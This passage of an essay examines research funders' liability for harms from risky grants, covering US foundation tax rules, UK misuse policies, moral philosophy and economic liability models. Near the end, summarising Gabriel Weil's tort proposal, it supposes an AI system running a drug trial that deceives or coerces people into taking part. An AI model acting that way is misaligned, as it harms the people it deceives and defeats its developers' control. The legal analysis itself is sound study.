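Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes private foundations on certain kinds of spending, including grants to organisations that are not public charities (or one of a few similar bodies), unless the foundation exercises "expenditure responsibility". According to the Internal Revenue Service's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, this means making all reasonable efforts to see that the grantee spends the money only for the purpose of the grant, getting full reports from the grantee, and reporting the grant to the agency.

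The requirement mostly affects grants to other private foundations, social welfare organisations and businesses. It also applies to foreign organisations, unless the foundation decides in good faith that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity. Universities, hospitals, government bodies and charities with broad public support are exempt, so most academic research falls outside the rule. In the example grant, the foundation would have to make an inquiry under section 4945 if a start-up company ran the project, but not if it took place at a university.

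Where the rule applies, the foundation must first make a "limited inquiry" into the grantee's history, experience and management. The U.S. Treasury's *Reg. 53.4945-5 Grants to Organizations* gives examples of what is enough. In one, a new group wants to open neighbourhood clinics for drug users. The foundation learns that one of its officials has an arrest record, so it checks police records and interviews his probation officer. The group has never run a similar project, but the foundation may still make the grant because its managers have good reason to think the group's officials are well qualified. In another example, a foundation considers supporting a programme of medical research fellowships. It knows that the programme has a good reputation and that another foundation was satisfied with how the programme spent an earlier grant, so it need not inquire further. Neither example mentions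 whether the clinics or the research could hurt anyone.

The grantee must also agree in writing to return any money it does not use for the grant's purpose, report every year, let the foundation inspect its books, and spend nothing on lobbying or elections. If the foundation discovers that the grantee has diverted money, it must try to recover it and hold back further payments. Foundations also need to document their supervision. The law firm Adler & Colvin describes a 1989 case in which the Tax Court ruled against a foundation that had supervised its grantees well enough but had not documented it properly.

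A foundation that breaks these rules owes a tax, and managers who approved the grant may owe one too. The U.S. Treasury's *Reg. 53.4945-1 Taxes on Taxable Expenditures* still lists the foundation's rate as 10% of the grant, but the IRS explains that Congress doubled most such rates in 2006. At 20%, the tax on a $2 million grant would be $400,000, all of which would go to the government and none to people injured by the grantee.

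The main regulation does not deal with a funder's liability for injuries to outsiders. It describes a private foundation as "not an insurer of the activity of the organization" that it supports, but the next sentence makes the meaning of this phrase much narrower. A foundation that follows the rules will not ordinarily owe the separate taxes on lobbying and electioneering if its grantee turns out to have done either. If a laboratory spent every dollar on the approved experiment, filed perfect reports and caused a citywide outbreak, the foundation would still have met its expenditure responsibility in full.

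The rules are also easier on foundations that give through intermediaries. If the intermediary chooses the subgrant recipients independently, the foundation has no responsibility for the subgrants under section 4945, even if it has reason to believe that certain organisations will benefit. When the intermediary is a public charity, the foundation need not exercise expenditure responsibility over the intermediary either. Adler & Colvin note that many foundations follow most of the expenditure responsibility procedure for all their grants as good practice. Often, though, the rules don't require any of it.

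### Directors' duties

The directors of an American charity owe their duty of care to the charity. Suppose a director approves the example grant without reading the file, and the foundation then spends millions on legal fees after a disaster. The director may have failed the foundation, and a state attorney general could step in to protect its assets. Someone who caught the disease could not sue over the same failure, because the director did not owe them that duty.

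The tax rule on investments has the same focus. The U.S. Treasury's *Reg. 53.4944-1 Initial Taxes* imposes a tax on a foundation that invests in a way that jeopardises its own charitable purposes. Harm to strangers can matter indirectly, since a foundation established to prevent pandemics arguably betrays its purpose if it funds work that makes one more likely. But an attorney general bringing that case would act for the charity and the public interest in it, and any money the directors had to repay would go to the foundation.

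### Checks for misuse

Several British funders consider whether research that goes as planned could still help somebody do harm, a danger that American tax law ignores. In 2015 the medical charity Wellcome and two public research councils, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council and the Medical Research Council, described their shared approach in *Managing risks of research misuse*. They asked applicants about short- and medium-term risks of misuse, told outside reviewers to consider those risks, and gave funding committees a process for handling concerns. They also revised their guidelines on good research practice and required researchers to report any new risk that emerged during a project.

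These funders preferred to leave most of the work to "self-governance by the scientific community" and admitted that their checks would not stop somebody who set out to do harm. They have since become stricter. BBSRC and MRC issued a new joint policy in October 2025, and reviewers would now assess how well applicants had identified the risks, according to the University of Nottingham's *UKRI/BBSRC Policy Updates and UKRI Funding Service Function Changes*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national agency to which both councils belong, planned to add a question to its application form from early 2026, according to its *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*. UKRI's *Biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* includes considering alternative approaches among the agency's current principles. A reviewer could ask, for example, whether applicants could answer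 the same scientific question using a harmless relative of a virus.

Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* applies to everything the charity funds, including research that uses AI and work on "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Wellcome can take action against grantees who break its conditions, and may treat them more leniently if they report the breach themselves. This leniency is a sensible incentive because a funder has few other ways to learn about a problem inside a laboratory.

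The weak point in a funder's due diligence is its reliance on scientists to spot the risks in their own work. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) surveyed 127 life scientists at a leading American university, asking how often a typical scientist in their field should think about various risks and how often they did so themselves. For deliberate misuse, only one of seven faculty members and one of 24 other researchers met their own standard. Most of those asked accepted that considering misuse was at least unofficially their responsibility, but only 13% of participants had received any training in it. The groups compared on misuse were very small and came from one university, and nearly all participants worked in laboratories with fairly low-risk organisms, so some may have had little risk of misuse to think about. Still, a funder that asks applicants to describe the risks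 of misuse will often be asking people who have never considered them.

None of these policies gives a victim a right to sue. But if a court ever decided that a funder owed a duty of care, a plaintiff could cite what Wellcome and UKRI already do as evidence of what a reasonable funder does.

### Culpable ignorance

Scientists have sometimes denied that they need to think about how others will use their discoveries. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) calls this view "scientific isolationism" and notes that science funders could hold it too. He argues against it by comparing knowledge with other tools. People expect a company that sells weapons, or chemicals that can be turned into illegal drugs, to consider what its customers will do with them. A company that does not intend any misuse may have a weaker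 obligation, but few people think it has none.

If funders ought to consider the uses and dangers of the research they pay for, those that don't are at fault. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, the philosopher Heather Douglas calls scientists negligent if they fail to think about plausible side effects, and reckless if they recognise them and do nothing. These two degrees of fault also apply to funders. A foundation that never sends a virology proposal to a virologist is negligent, while one that receives a virologist's warning and funds the work anyway, without a good reason, is reckless.

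This would discourage funders from asking questions, since a foundation that asks can end up in the worse category. Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity also favours funders that do not ask. The philosopher Holly Smith examined the problem in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). In one of her examples, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He does not know the treatment is dangerous, but would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith separates the "benighting act", in which someone fails to learn what they should, from the later "unwitting" act that causes the harm.

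Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor is to blame for the baby's injury or only for not reading the journal. He was trying to help when he treated the baby, and he had no bad motive. But doctors read journals so that they will not injure patients, so it seems artificial to blame him for the neglect and excuse him for its result. On either view, a foundation that chose not to ask did wrong, and it cannot use its ignorance to show that it behaved well.

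In practice, it is harder to decide when ignorance is culpable. A foundation may be unable to learn about a danger that no expert has imagined, but sometimes experts haven't imagined a danger only because nobody asked them to. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use* describes a team that used AI to discover drugs and had never considered that its work could be misused. A single question from a funder might have prompted it to do so. The article also argues that new dangers are most likely to appear in the fields that security officials watch least, because those officials concentrate on lists of known pathogens. A foundation that reviews only proposals involving a listed pathogen would therefore have a poor excuse for failing to foresee other dangers.

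A foundation that avoids a safety report so that it can later deny having seen it has no excuse, because it acted on a suspicion that the report contained bad news.

### Reckless grants that end well

In the example grant, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 99.99%. Most people would say it can still be wrong to impose the remaining 0.01% risk. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger has wronged the stranger even if the chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out.

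Ordinary life would be impossible if every imposed risk were wrong, because anyone who drives a car puts pedestrians in danger. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, mostly benefit from living in a society with cars and ambulances. A similar defence applies to vaccine research, because its benefits could reach the people it endangers. The defence is much less convincing for an experiment whose main benefit is a publication for the researchers.

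Suppose two foundations skip the same review and fund equally dangerous experiments, but only one laboratory has an outbreak. Do the foundations deserve different treatment? Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams discussed this kind of problem in a pair of 1976 papers, both called "Moral Luck". Nagel considered a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement. If there are pedestrians there, he has killed someone and people blame him severely, but if the pavement is empty, he is guilty of something much less serious. The driver had no control over whether anyone was there. Nagel saw a real conflict between the conviction that people answer only for what they control and the practice of judging them by results.

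Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander will not, which Williams called agent-regret, and there would be something wrong with him if he did not. *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results* (Heinrichs and Ergin Aslan, 2025) applies the idea to scientists whose results other people have misused. It seems reasonable to expect the same of funders. Program officers who felt no worse than a bystander about an outbreak caused by research they had funded would be hard to trust with another grant.

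Separating blame from the duty to compensate resolves much of the puzzle. The two foundations made the same decision with the same information, so they are equally to blame, but only one has victims to compensate. That foundation is unlucky to owe so much, but the victims were unlucky too, and they did nothing reckless. Some philosophers hold that results also affect blame, and criminal law gives this view some support, since it usually punishes murder more severely than attempted murder.

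There is also a practical reason to treat the foundations differently, since outsiders usually know more about results than about decisions. Suppose half of all funders back projects with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster and the other half back projects with a 1 in 100,000 chance. If all anyone knows about a funder is that its project ended in disaster, the odds are 10 to 1 that it belongs to the riskier half. But this reason disappears once investigators can read the files and see whether anybody reviewed the experiment. A funder whose one project ended safely is still about as likely to be in the riskier half as before. Anyone looking for reckless grantmaking would have to examine grants that ended well, since nearly all of the reckless ones will be among them.

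### When a review is worth its cost

A rule from negligence law gives a rough answer to how much a foundation should spend on due diligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty to keep someone on board depended on the burden of doing so (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

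When a precaution only reduces a risk, its cost should be compared with the expected harm it prevents. The example grant carries an expected harm of $100 million. Suppose a $200,000 safety review would cut the risk by 1%, from 1 in 10,000 to 0.99 in 10,000. That would prevent $1 million of expected harm, five times the cost of the review, so a foundation that skipped it would be negligent by Hand's test.

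The answer changes completely with the probability, which is a guess:

| Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Harm prevented by a 1% cut | Worth $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $1 million | Yes |
| 1 in 50,000 | $20 million | $200,000 | Breaks even |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $100,000 | No |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | $10,000 | No |

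Reviewers have few records to help them estimate a project's risk. *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?* reports 71 recorded exposures to pathogens between 1975 and 2016, probably an undercount. To estimate the chance of an exposure in one project from a figure like that, a reviewer would need to know how many experiments took place. The reviewer would also have to estimate the chance that an exposure infects someone and the chance that the infection spreads. If each of these three estimates were three times too high, the final probability would be 27 times too high, so a risk put at 1 in 10,000 would really be 1 in 270,000 and the review would be a waste of money.

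A foundation only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 1 in 50,000, which is easier than estimating it exactly. Some proposals are clearly above or below that threshold. For those near it, the foundation might start with a cheaper review, perhaps $5,000 for two experts to read the proposal, and pay for the full review only if the experts are worried.

The 1% is also a guess, and it depends on what happens after the review. If the laboratory would accept extra precautions, the full $1 million saving is possible. But if the foundation could only respond to bad findings by refusing the grant, there would be a 90% chance that other donors would replace its money. The expected saving would then fall to $100,000, half the cost of the review, unless the foundation could persuade those donors to refuse as well.

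Donors who do not talk to one another also face the unilateralist's curse. If five donors independently judge whether a dangerous project is worthwhile, and any one of them can fund it alone, it goes ahead when the most optimistic donor approves, even if the other four are right to refuse. One of the easiest due diligence checks is therefore to ask an applicant who else has turned the project down, and then to ask those funders why.

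Hand's formula has limits that better estimates would not remove. It treats a death as a sum of money and adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Evans makes a related complaint about dual-use research, which people could use for good or harm. He argues that multiplying the size of a possible harm or benefit by its likelihood neglects the social setting in which people use science. The burden of a review can also exceed its fee, because delaying useful research may lead to deaths. Even so, critics can check a foundation's guesses if it has worked through the calculation and published them.

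### Wasted grants and harmful grants

Ambitious funders have a general defence against being judged on their failures. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, called its approach "hits-based giving" and compared it to venture capital, where a few huge successes can pay for many failures. A foundation like this expects most of its bold grants to achieve little. If critics punished it for each one, its staff would retreat to safe projects that others would have funded anyway.

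This is a good argument about grants that fail by achieving nothing. An investor in a failed start-up loses only the investment, and the foundation would likewise lose only its $2 million if the example grant produced no results. The disaster would cost other people $1 trillion, which is 500,000 times as much. A few successes can make up for many losses of $2 million, but hardly any portfolio of grants could make up for a loss that large.

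The losses also fall on different people. A wasted grant deprives someone who could have made better use of the money but usually had no right to it, whereas strangers have a right not to be infected and never agreed to take the foundation's risks. UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026, separates research that could be misused from research that is "high risk" only because its outcome is uncertain. A foundation could do the same by scoring each proposal separately for its chance of failure and for the harm it could do to outsiders. It could then fund projects that are likely to fail without also accepting a high risk of harm.

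The distinction between grants that fail and grants that cause harm means that a hits-based funder cannot excuse injuring someone by saying that most of its grants fail. It does not require a rule against ever endangering outsiders, which such funders can fairly say would stop a lot of valuable medical research.

### Who should assess the risk

A foundation with a small staff might object that scientists and regulators are better placed to judge an experiment. In *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, Lev and Keren (2025) ask how to divide this work. They first reject the view that the benefits of science are so important that scientists should ignore misuse, since those benefits do not always outweigh the risks. They then consider the opposite view, which they call the maximalist claim, that scientists alone are responsible because they understand their research best.

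Lev and Keren then consider two ways scientists could carry the responsibility alone. One is to follow the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that serious possible harm justifies action even before anyone has proved the danger. They find that it gives scientists little guidance. The other is for scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work, but scientists are prone to mistakes because of biases and gaps in their knowledge. Lev and Keren therefore propose sharing the responsibility with others who can produce a fuller and less biased analysis.

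Funders are partly qualified for this job because they see many proposals and can compare them, can pay for outside experts, and get involved before the experiment starts. But they are biased too. A program officer who has spent six months developing a grant wants it to succeed almost as much as the scientist does. It is probably best for the funder to make sure an assessment happens and for someone with no stake in the grant to do it.

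When due diligence is divided, each party may assume that another has done it. The university may rely on the funder's reviewers, who may rely on the university's safety committee. Thomas Douglas considers the idea that scientists may leave the uses of their work to others under a "division of moral labour", and concludes that it could excuse very little. A funder could rely on such a division only if the others were doing their part. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*, which covers the year to July 2026, gives some reason to doubt that they are. It warns that new biological technologies are developing faster than policy can adapt, which leaves gaps in oversight.

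Other work from 2026 also treats the problem as shared. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones argues that it is a mistake to concentrate on what researchers intended, because nobody can oversee everything that happens to research as it moves between settings. This conflicts with the 2015 statement by Wellcome and the research councils that "ultimately what matters most is people's motives". Williams-Jones would ask who is in a position to notice a risk and whether they are able and willing to act. Funders are often in that position, because they influence how scientists organise their work and what they gain from it. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2026), an article in the journal *Bioethics*, calls for international engagement and appeals to the precautionary principle. That would help with research that crosses borders, but Lev and Keren's objection still applies,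 since a funder also has to know which precautions to take.

In the example grant, five funders might each pay for a separate review, or each assume that another had done so. They would save money and be safer if they chose one funder to commission a single review, and all five shared the $200,000 cost and received the report. None could then claim not to have known what was in the report.

### Leif Wenar's charge against donors

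A funder can know about harms and still say too little about them. The philosopher Leif Wenar made this accusation in "The Deaths of Effective Altruism", a March 2024 *Wired* article. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide where donations do the most good, and one of Wenar's main targets was the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argued that donors count the lives their aid saves and overlook the people it hurts. One of his examples was that people used anti-malaria bed nets for fishing, and that this might damage fish stocks.

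GiveWell replied that its research takes side effects into account, that most of Wenar's information was publicly available on its own website, and that parts of his article were misleading or inaccurate. The reply appears in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024). In *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people* (2024), the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, objected that Wenar's case depended on the premise that development aid generally does more harm than good. If true, that premise would condemn government aid and the work of long-established charities as much as effective altruism.

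Participants in the forum discussion added that many of the side effects GiveWell leaves out are good, and that nobody could foresee every consequence of a gift. One of them distinguished the complaint that GiveWell leaves out side effects from a more serious one, that it might know about harms and fail to count them or be honest about them. Wenar's examples do little to prove the more serious complaint, because many came from GiveWell's own pages. Another participant thought the real contrast was between the careful research reports and the confident summaries next to the donation button.

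Wenar's article is a weak argument that aid does more harm than good, because a list of harms cannot show that they outweigh the lives saved. It is stronger as a demand that donors acknowledge the people they hurt. GiveWell may well be right to recommend a programme whose benefits outweigh its harms. But someone injured by the programme is no better off because it saved someone else, and may still be owed an explanation or help.

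When it announces a grant, a research foundation could publish the main harms its reviewers foresaw and its reasons for going ahead. This would be fairly straightforward for laboratory accidents. For research that could be turned into a weapon, a detailed public list of dangers might help an attacker, so the foundation would do better to give the full assessment to a regulator or an independent reviewer and say publicly only that it had done so.

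## Economic models of making funders pay

In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a research site at Pirbright, in southern England, because of badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so the government paid for the compulsory slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses the outbreak to illustrate the standard economic point that people take too much risk when others bear the losses. Economists call such losses externalities, and their usual remedy is to make the decision-maker pay for them.

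Economists have two reasons to consider making the funder, as well as the laboratory, pay for harm. The funder often has more money to lose, and it may be able to change what the laboratory does. The aim is to find a rule that leads people to take sensible precautions, not to assign blame, so the rule might make a funder pay even if it did nothing wrong.

### The judgment-proof problem

The threat of damages deters defendants only up to the amount they can lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat an accident resulting in $100,000 in damages exactly like one resulting in $30,000.

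In his model, a person takes care that costs x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident causes a loss L. The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus expected accident losses. But a person whose assets, y, are smaller than L can lose only y. Under strict liability, such a person (if indifferent to risk) minimises x + p(x)y, and so takes too little care, or none if y is small enough. They may also take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to bear the whole loss.

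Suppose a legislature made the foundation in the example grant strictly liable for all the harm the project causes. The foundation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its $500 million, so its expected payment is $50,000, while the expected harm is $100 million. The safety review from the previous section, which costs $200,000 and cuts the risk by 1%, would prevent $1 million of expected harm but save the foundation only $500. A foundation that cared only about its own money would spend at most $50,000, even to remove the risk completely.

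Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a defendant who takes due care escapes liability rather than making it less likely. If courts treated the $200,000 review as due care, a foundation with more than $2 billion would find it cheaper to commission the review than to risk its assets. Under strict liability, it would need $200 billion. These figures assume, as Shavell does, that a careless party is liable for the whole loss. A real court would also ask whether the review would have prevented the disaster, and a review that removes 1% of the risk probably would not have.

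Making the foundation liable increases the financial pressure on the project. If the laboratory had $10 million in assets and was the only defendant, its expected payment would be $1,000. Adding the foundation raises the total expected payment to $51,000, which is still only about 0.05% of the $100 million in expected harm. Funder liability is far more useful for smaller disasters. If the worst possible outcome were an outbreak costing $400 million, the foundation could pay for all of it and would have reason to consider the full expected harm.

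One remedy Shavell considered is to extend liability to other parties, which reduces risk to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Another is to require a minimum level of assets, although this excludes people who could pay for the expected losses but not the actual ones. The five funders in the example could raise $100 million between them, but no foundation has $1 trillion.

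A third remedy is compulsory insurance. Few parties in this position would insure voluntarily. Full cover for the example grant would cost at least $100 million, and $99.95 million of that would pay for losses the foundation would never have to bear. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that compulsory insurance can also keep parties with few assets from taking part in an activity, and that it tends to improve care only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are.

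### How a lender's liability changes a borrower's care

The formal models closest to research funding are about banks. CERCLA, or Superfund, a 1980 American law on toxic waste, made the owners and operators of a polluted site pay to clean it up. Some courts extended this to banks that had lent to the polluter. In *Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in the borrower's finances to be able to influence how the borrower treated waste. The court expected this to encourage banks to investigate borrowers and insist on safe practices.

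Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed how making lenders liable could instead make accidents more frequent. He assumed that the bank cannot write a contract that specifies how careful the borrower must be, that an accident bankrupts the borrower, and that competition forces banks to lend at cost. A liable bank has to charge more to cover the damages it may owe. The borrower pays the extra charge only if there is no accident, since an accident leaves it with nothing either way. The charge therefore reduces what the borrower gains by avoiding an accident.

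Suppose a chemical firm borrows $4.5 million for a project that will bring in $10 million, or nothing if there is an accident. An accident would also do $18 million of damage to the neighbours. The owner can lower the chance of an accident from 15% to 10% with effort that she values at $200,000.

If the bank is not liable, it asks for $5 million back, because a 90% chance of $5 million covers the loan. The owner keeps the other $5 million if all goes well. Lowering the risk by five percentage points is worth $250,000 to her, so she makes the effort. If the bank is liable for the full $18 million, it has to ask for $7 million. The owner then keeps only $3 million, so the effort is worth $150,000 to her and she stops making it. The chance of an accident rises to 15%, so the bank has to charge still more.

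Pitchford concluded that partial liability is the most efficient. In this example, the bank could be liable for up to $9 million, half the damage, before the owner stopped taking care. Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, describe the result as a conflict between fairness and efficiency, since higher liability compensates more victims but may also increase their number. They also criticize Pitchford's argument for taking the owner's wealth as given. If the bank could find an owner rich enough to cover the damage, it would have reason to do so, and the conflict would disappear.

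*Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (Boyer and Laffont 1994; journal version 1997) models how full liability for a bank affects its lending and the borrowing firm's care. Full liability leads to the right amount of both if the bank can observe the firm's profits and safety work, but makes the bank lend too little if it cannot observe profits.

The outcome is worse when the bank cannot observe safety work. The bank cannot fine a firm with no assets, so it has to reward the firm for avoiding accidents. Suppose the bank in the example has no competitors and could demand the firm's entire $10 million. To get the owner to take care, it would have to let her keep at least $4 million if there were no accident, which would cost the bank $3.6 million on average. Her care would save the bank only $1.4 million in expected damages and lost repayments, so even a fully liable bank would rather lend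 to a careless firm. The bank would prefer a careful firm only if its liability exceeded $62 million, but it would then lose money on the loan and refuse to lend.

This project would be well worth doing if done carefully, but no level of liability alone would achieve this. Boyer and Laffont suggest that such cases need two policies, for example heavy liability combined with a subsidy for lenders that fund the project.

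### Evidence from American factories

Other economists changed Pitchford's assumptions and reached the opposite conclusion. A bank with strong bargaining power can reward a borrower for avoiding accidents, and the more liability it faces, the more reason it has to do so. A bank that sees small spills can also penalise them, which encourages the borrower to prevent large ones. In a reply, Pitchford (2001) accepted that a creditor's bargaining power weakens the perverse effect he had found.

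A 1996 American law made it possible to test these predictions by overturning the *Fleet Factors* ruling, which had bound courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Aymeric Bellon's *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026) compares firms whose lenders became less exposed to clean-up costs with firms whose lenders saw less change. The first group polluted more and cut investment in pollution control by 14.7%, with only small effects on production and employment. The paper's 2021 version found that pollution rose most among firms that were heavily in debt or close to bankruptcy. This suggests that banks had been using their influence to make borrowers cleaner, contrary to Pitchford's prediction.

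The result is good evidence that liability for financiers can work, though it comes from a single change in the law and concerns secured loans to factories. The models can predict the direction of liability's effect under stated conditions, such as whether the financier can see safety work, but not its size. Bellon measured the effect for American factories in the 1990s, but nobody has a comparable figure for research funders.

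### Why a foundation is not a bank

In Pitchford's model, full liability backfires because the lender charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate. A foundation cannot do this because it does not expect its money back. If it is liable, it can attach conditions, give less or refuse the grant. Giving less might have a similar effect to a higher interest rate if the grantee responded by cutting its spending on safety.

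Unlike a firm, a laboratory usually has no profit to lose in an accident, but it does want its grant renewed. A foundation could therefore use renewal to reward safe work, much as the bank in Boyer and Laffont's model uses money. But the laboratory might then hide its accidents, especially small ones that the foundation could not discover for itself.

The most important difference is that a bank shares in a project's success. If the example project led to a vaccine worth billions of dollars, the foundation would receive none of it. A funder that cared only about money would refuse all risky research if it had to pay for every harm, but it would also have no reason to make grants at all. Real foundations make grants because they care about the benefits. A foundation that cared equally about the people its grants might injure would take proper precautions without the threat of liability. The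 case for liability is therefore that funders care more about their successes than about their victims. That is plausible, since successes attract praise and most risky grants never injure anyone, but the lender models don't account for this imbalance.

### Adding the risk to the research budget

Farquhar and colleagues propose charging for risk before the research begins. They argue that an experiment's benefits are much harder to estimate than its dangers, because scientists often cannot list the possible discoveries. Grant reviewers are used to comparing uncertain benefits with a known cost. If someone else priced the risk and added it to the budget, reviewers could keep judging the science and still account for its full cost to society.

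In the example grant, this would add $100 million to a $10 million budget and raise the foundation's 20% share from $2 million to $22 million. Few funders would pay that. But if the laboratory found a method that lowered the chance of disaster to 1 in a million, the charge would fall to $1 million and the foundation's share to $2.2 million, so the scientists would have a strong reason to look for such a method.

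Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways to set the price. The first is to make laboratories liable for accidents even without negligence and require them to buy insurance. Insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk. They could also offer discounts to laboratories with better equipment. But no insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so the law would have to cap the liability. With a cap of $10 billion, a fair premium for the example project would be $1 million, or 1% of the expected harm. The market would also be small, and an insurer might spend more on modelling the risk than it could earn from premiums.

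American nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required operators to buy as much insurance as the market offers. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, operators must now also contribute to a shared pool of more than $10 billion. Farquhar and colleagues warn that operators do not have to set this money aside in advance, which leaves the whole industry with a large uninsured risk.

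The second approach is for a public body to estimate the risk and charge the laboratory. This avoids the judgment-proof problem, because funders pay for the expected harm in advance and nobody has to pay $1 trillion afterwards. It also covers deliberate misuse, where a court might never establish who was liable. But officials would not lose money if their estimates were wrong, and scientists or politicians might press them to change the price.

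Either approach would take money from research unless budgets rose. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the public already subsidises risky research by bearing the losses from its accidents, and that governments could raise science budgets to compensate. Risky projects would still become more expensive than safe ones. They also suggest barring insurers from raising premiums after a laboratory reports an accident, so that laboratories are not discouraged from reporting.

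The main difficulty is agreeing on the probability of harm. In *Moratorium on Research Intended to Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby combined the rate of past infections in high-containment laboratories with estimates of how likely one infection is to spread widely. They put the chance of a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year that a laboratory works on a dangerous, transmissible flu virus. In 2015 Ron Fouchier, whose team had made a strain of H5N1 bird flu that spread between ferrets, gave an estimate of less than one accident in 33 billion years. He argued that general records were a poor guide to a laboratory with extra precautions such as vaccinated staff.

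For a pandemic costing $1 trillion, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply an annual charge of $100 million to $1 billion, while Fouchier's imply about $30. A later study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for the US government estimated the risk of accidents numerically but described the benefits only in words. According to Farquhar and colleagues, it also concluded that the risk of deliberate misuse was at least as large as the risk of accidents, so a charge based on accidents alone would be too low.

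Publishing a price at least forces each side to defend its assumptions, and a sensible regulator would not simply adopt a laboratory's own figure. But a price that could be wrong by a factor of a million is little help in deciding which projects to fund. Pricing is more promising for risks with better historical data, such as escapes of animal diseases like the one at Pirbright.

### Punitive damages for near misses

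The law professor Gabriel Weil has tried to solve the judgment-proof problem for AI companies. He argues in Noema that a company facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care whether a disaster gets bigger. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) proposes charging companies for uninsurable disasters that have not happened, by adding punitive damages when their systems cause smaller, related harms.

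His example, in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is an AI system that runs a drug trial and cannot find enough volunteers. It deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The incident reveals that the system did not behave as its developers intended, and a system with more ambitious goals might have caused a catastrophe. If releasing it had created a 1 in a million chance of human extinction, the company would owe punitive damages equal to a millionth of the value of human extinction, spread across the lawsuits over related harms. Each plaintiff's share would be:

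S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is the total loss that all plaintiffs could be expected to recover. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all injuries. If N is $100 million and a plaintiff suffered $2 million of an expected $20 million in losses, the punitive award would be $10 million. If precautions against that kind of injury reduced the risk of catastrophe only half as much as average, the award would be $5 million.

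Courts could not easily adopt this. American law generally allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. Juries would also need an estimate of N, which he hopes tests of AI models could provide. According to Harvard College (2026), the plan he presented in February 2026 also included strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

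Weil aimed the proposal at companies that train and release AI systems, and as the law stands it would not reach most funders. Punitive damages can only be added to a successful claim, and under the New York rulings the victim of a small accident has no more of a claim against a distant foundation than the victim of a large one. A legislature could change that. Suppose the project in the example grant could also cause a minor accident that warns of the major one. The table shows how much difference such a change might then make, leaving out compensation for the minor accident itself.

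| Chance of a minor accident | Punitive damages needed to charge $100 million on average | Most the foundation could expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $200 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 5 | $500 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion | $50 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $500,000 |

If minor accidents are fairly common, the foundation's expected payment is far larger than the $50,000 it would be if courts waited for the disaster. If they are rare, the damages needed exceed the foundation's assets, and it is again judgment-proof. Weil concedes that his framework would not work well if developers expected few warning incidents. He also recognises that a company might try to eliminate the warnings without reducing the underlying danger, which is why the formula gives so much weight to whether the same measures reduce the risk of both minor accidents and disaster.

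One of his practical suggestions would make the charge too small. He says courts could measure CT by the harm a system has actually done. The total award would then be $100 million whenever a minor accident occurred, so a foundation with a 1 in 10 chance of such an accident would pay only $10 million on average.

Weil argues in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that if one AI laboratory's progress leads its rivals to hurry and take less care, holding the first laboratory liable for the resulting harm would be neither appropriate nor feasible. A foundation that funded that progress is even further removed from the harm.

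### Which funders would withdraw

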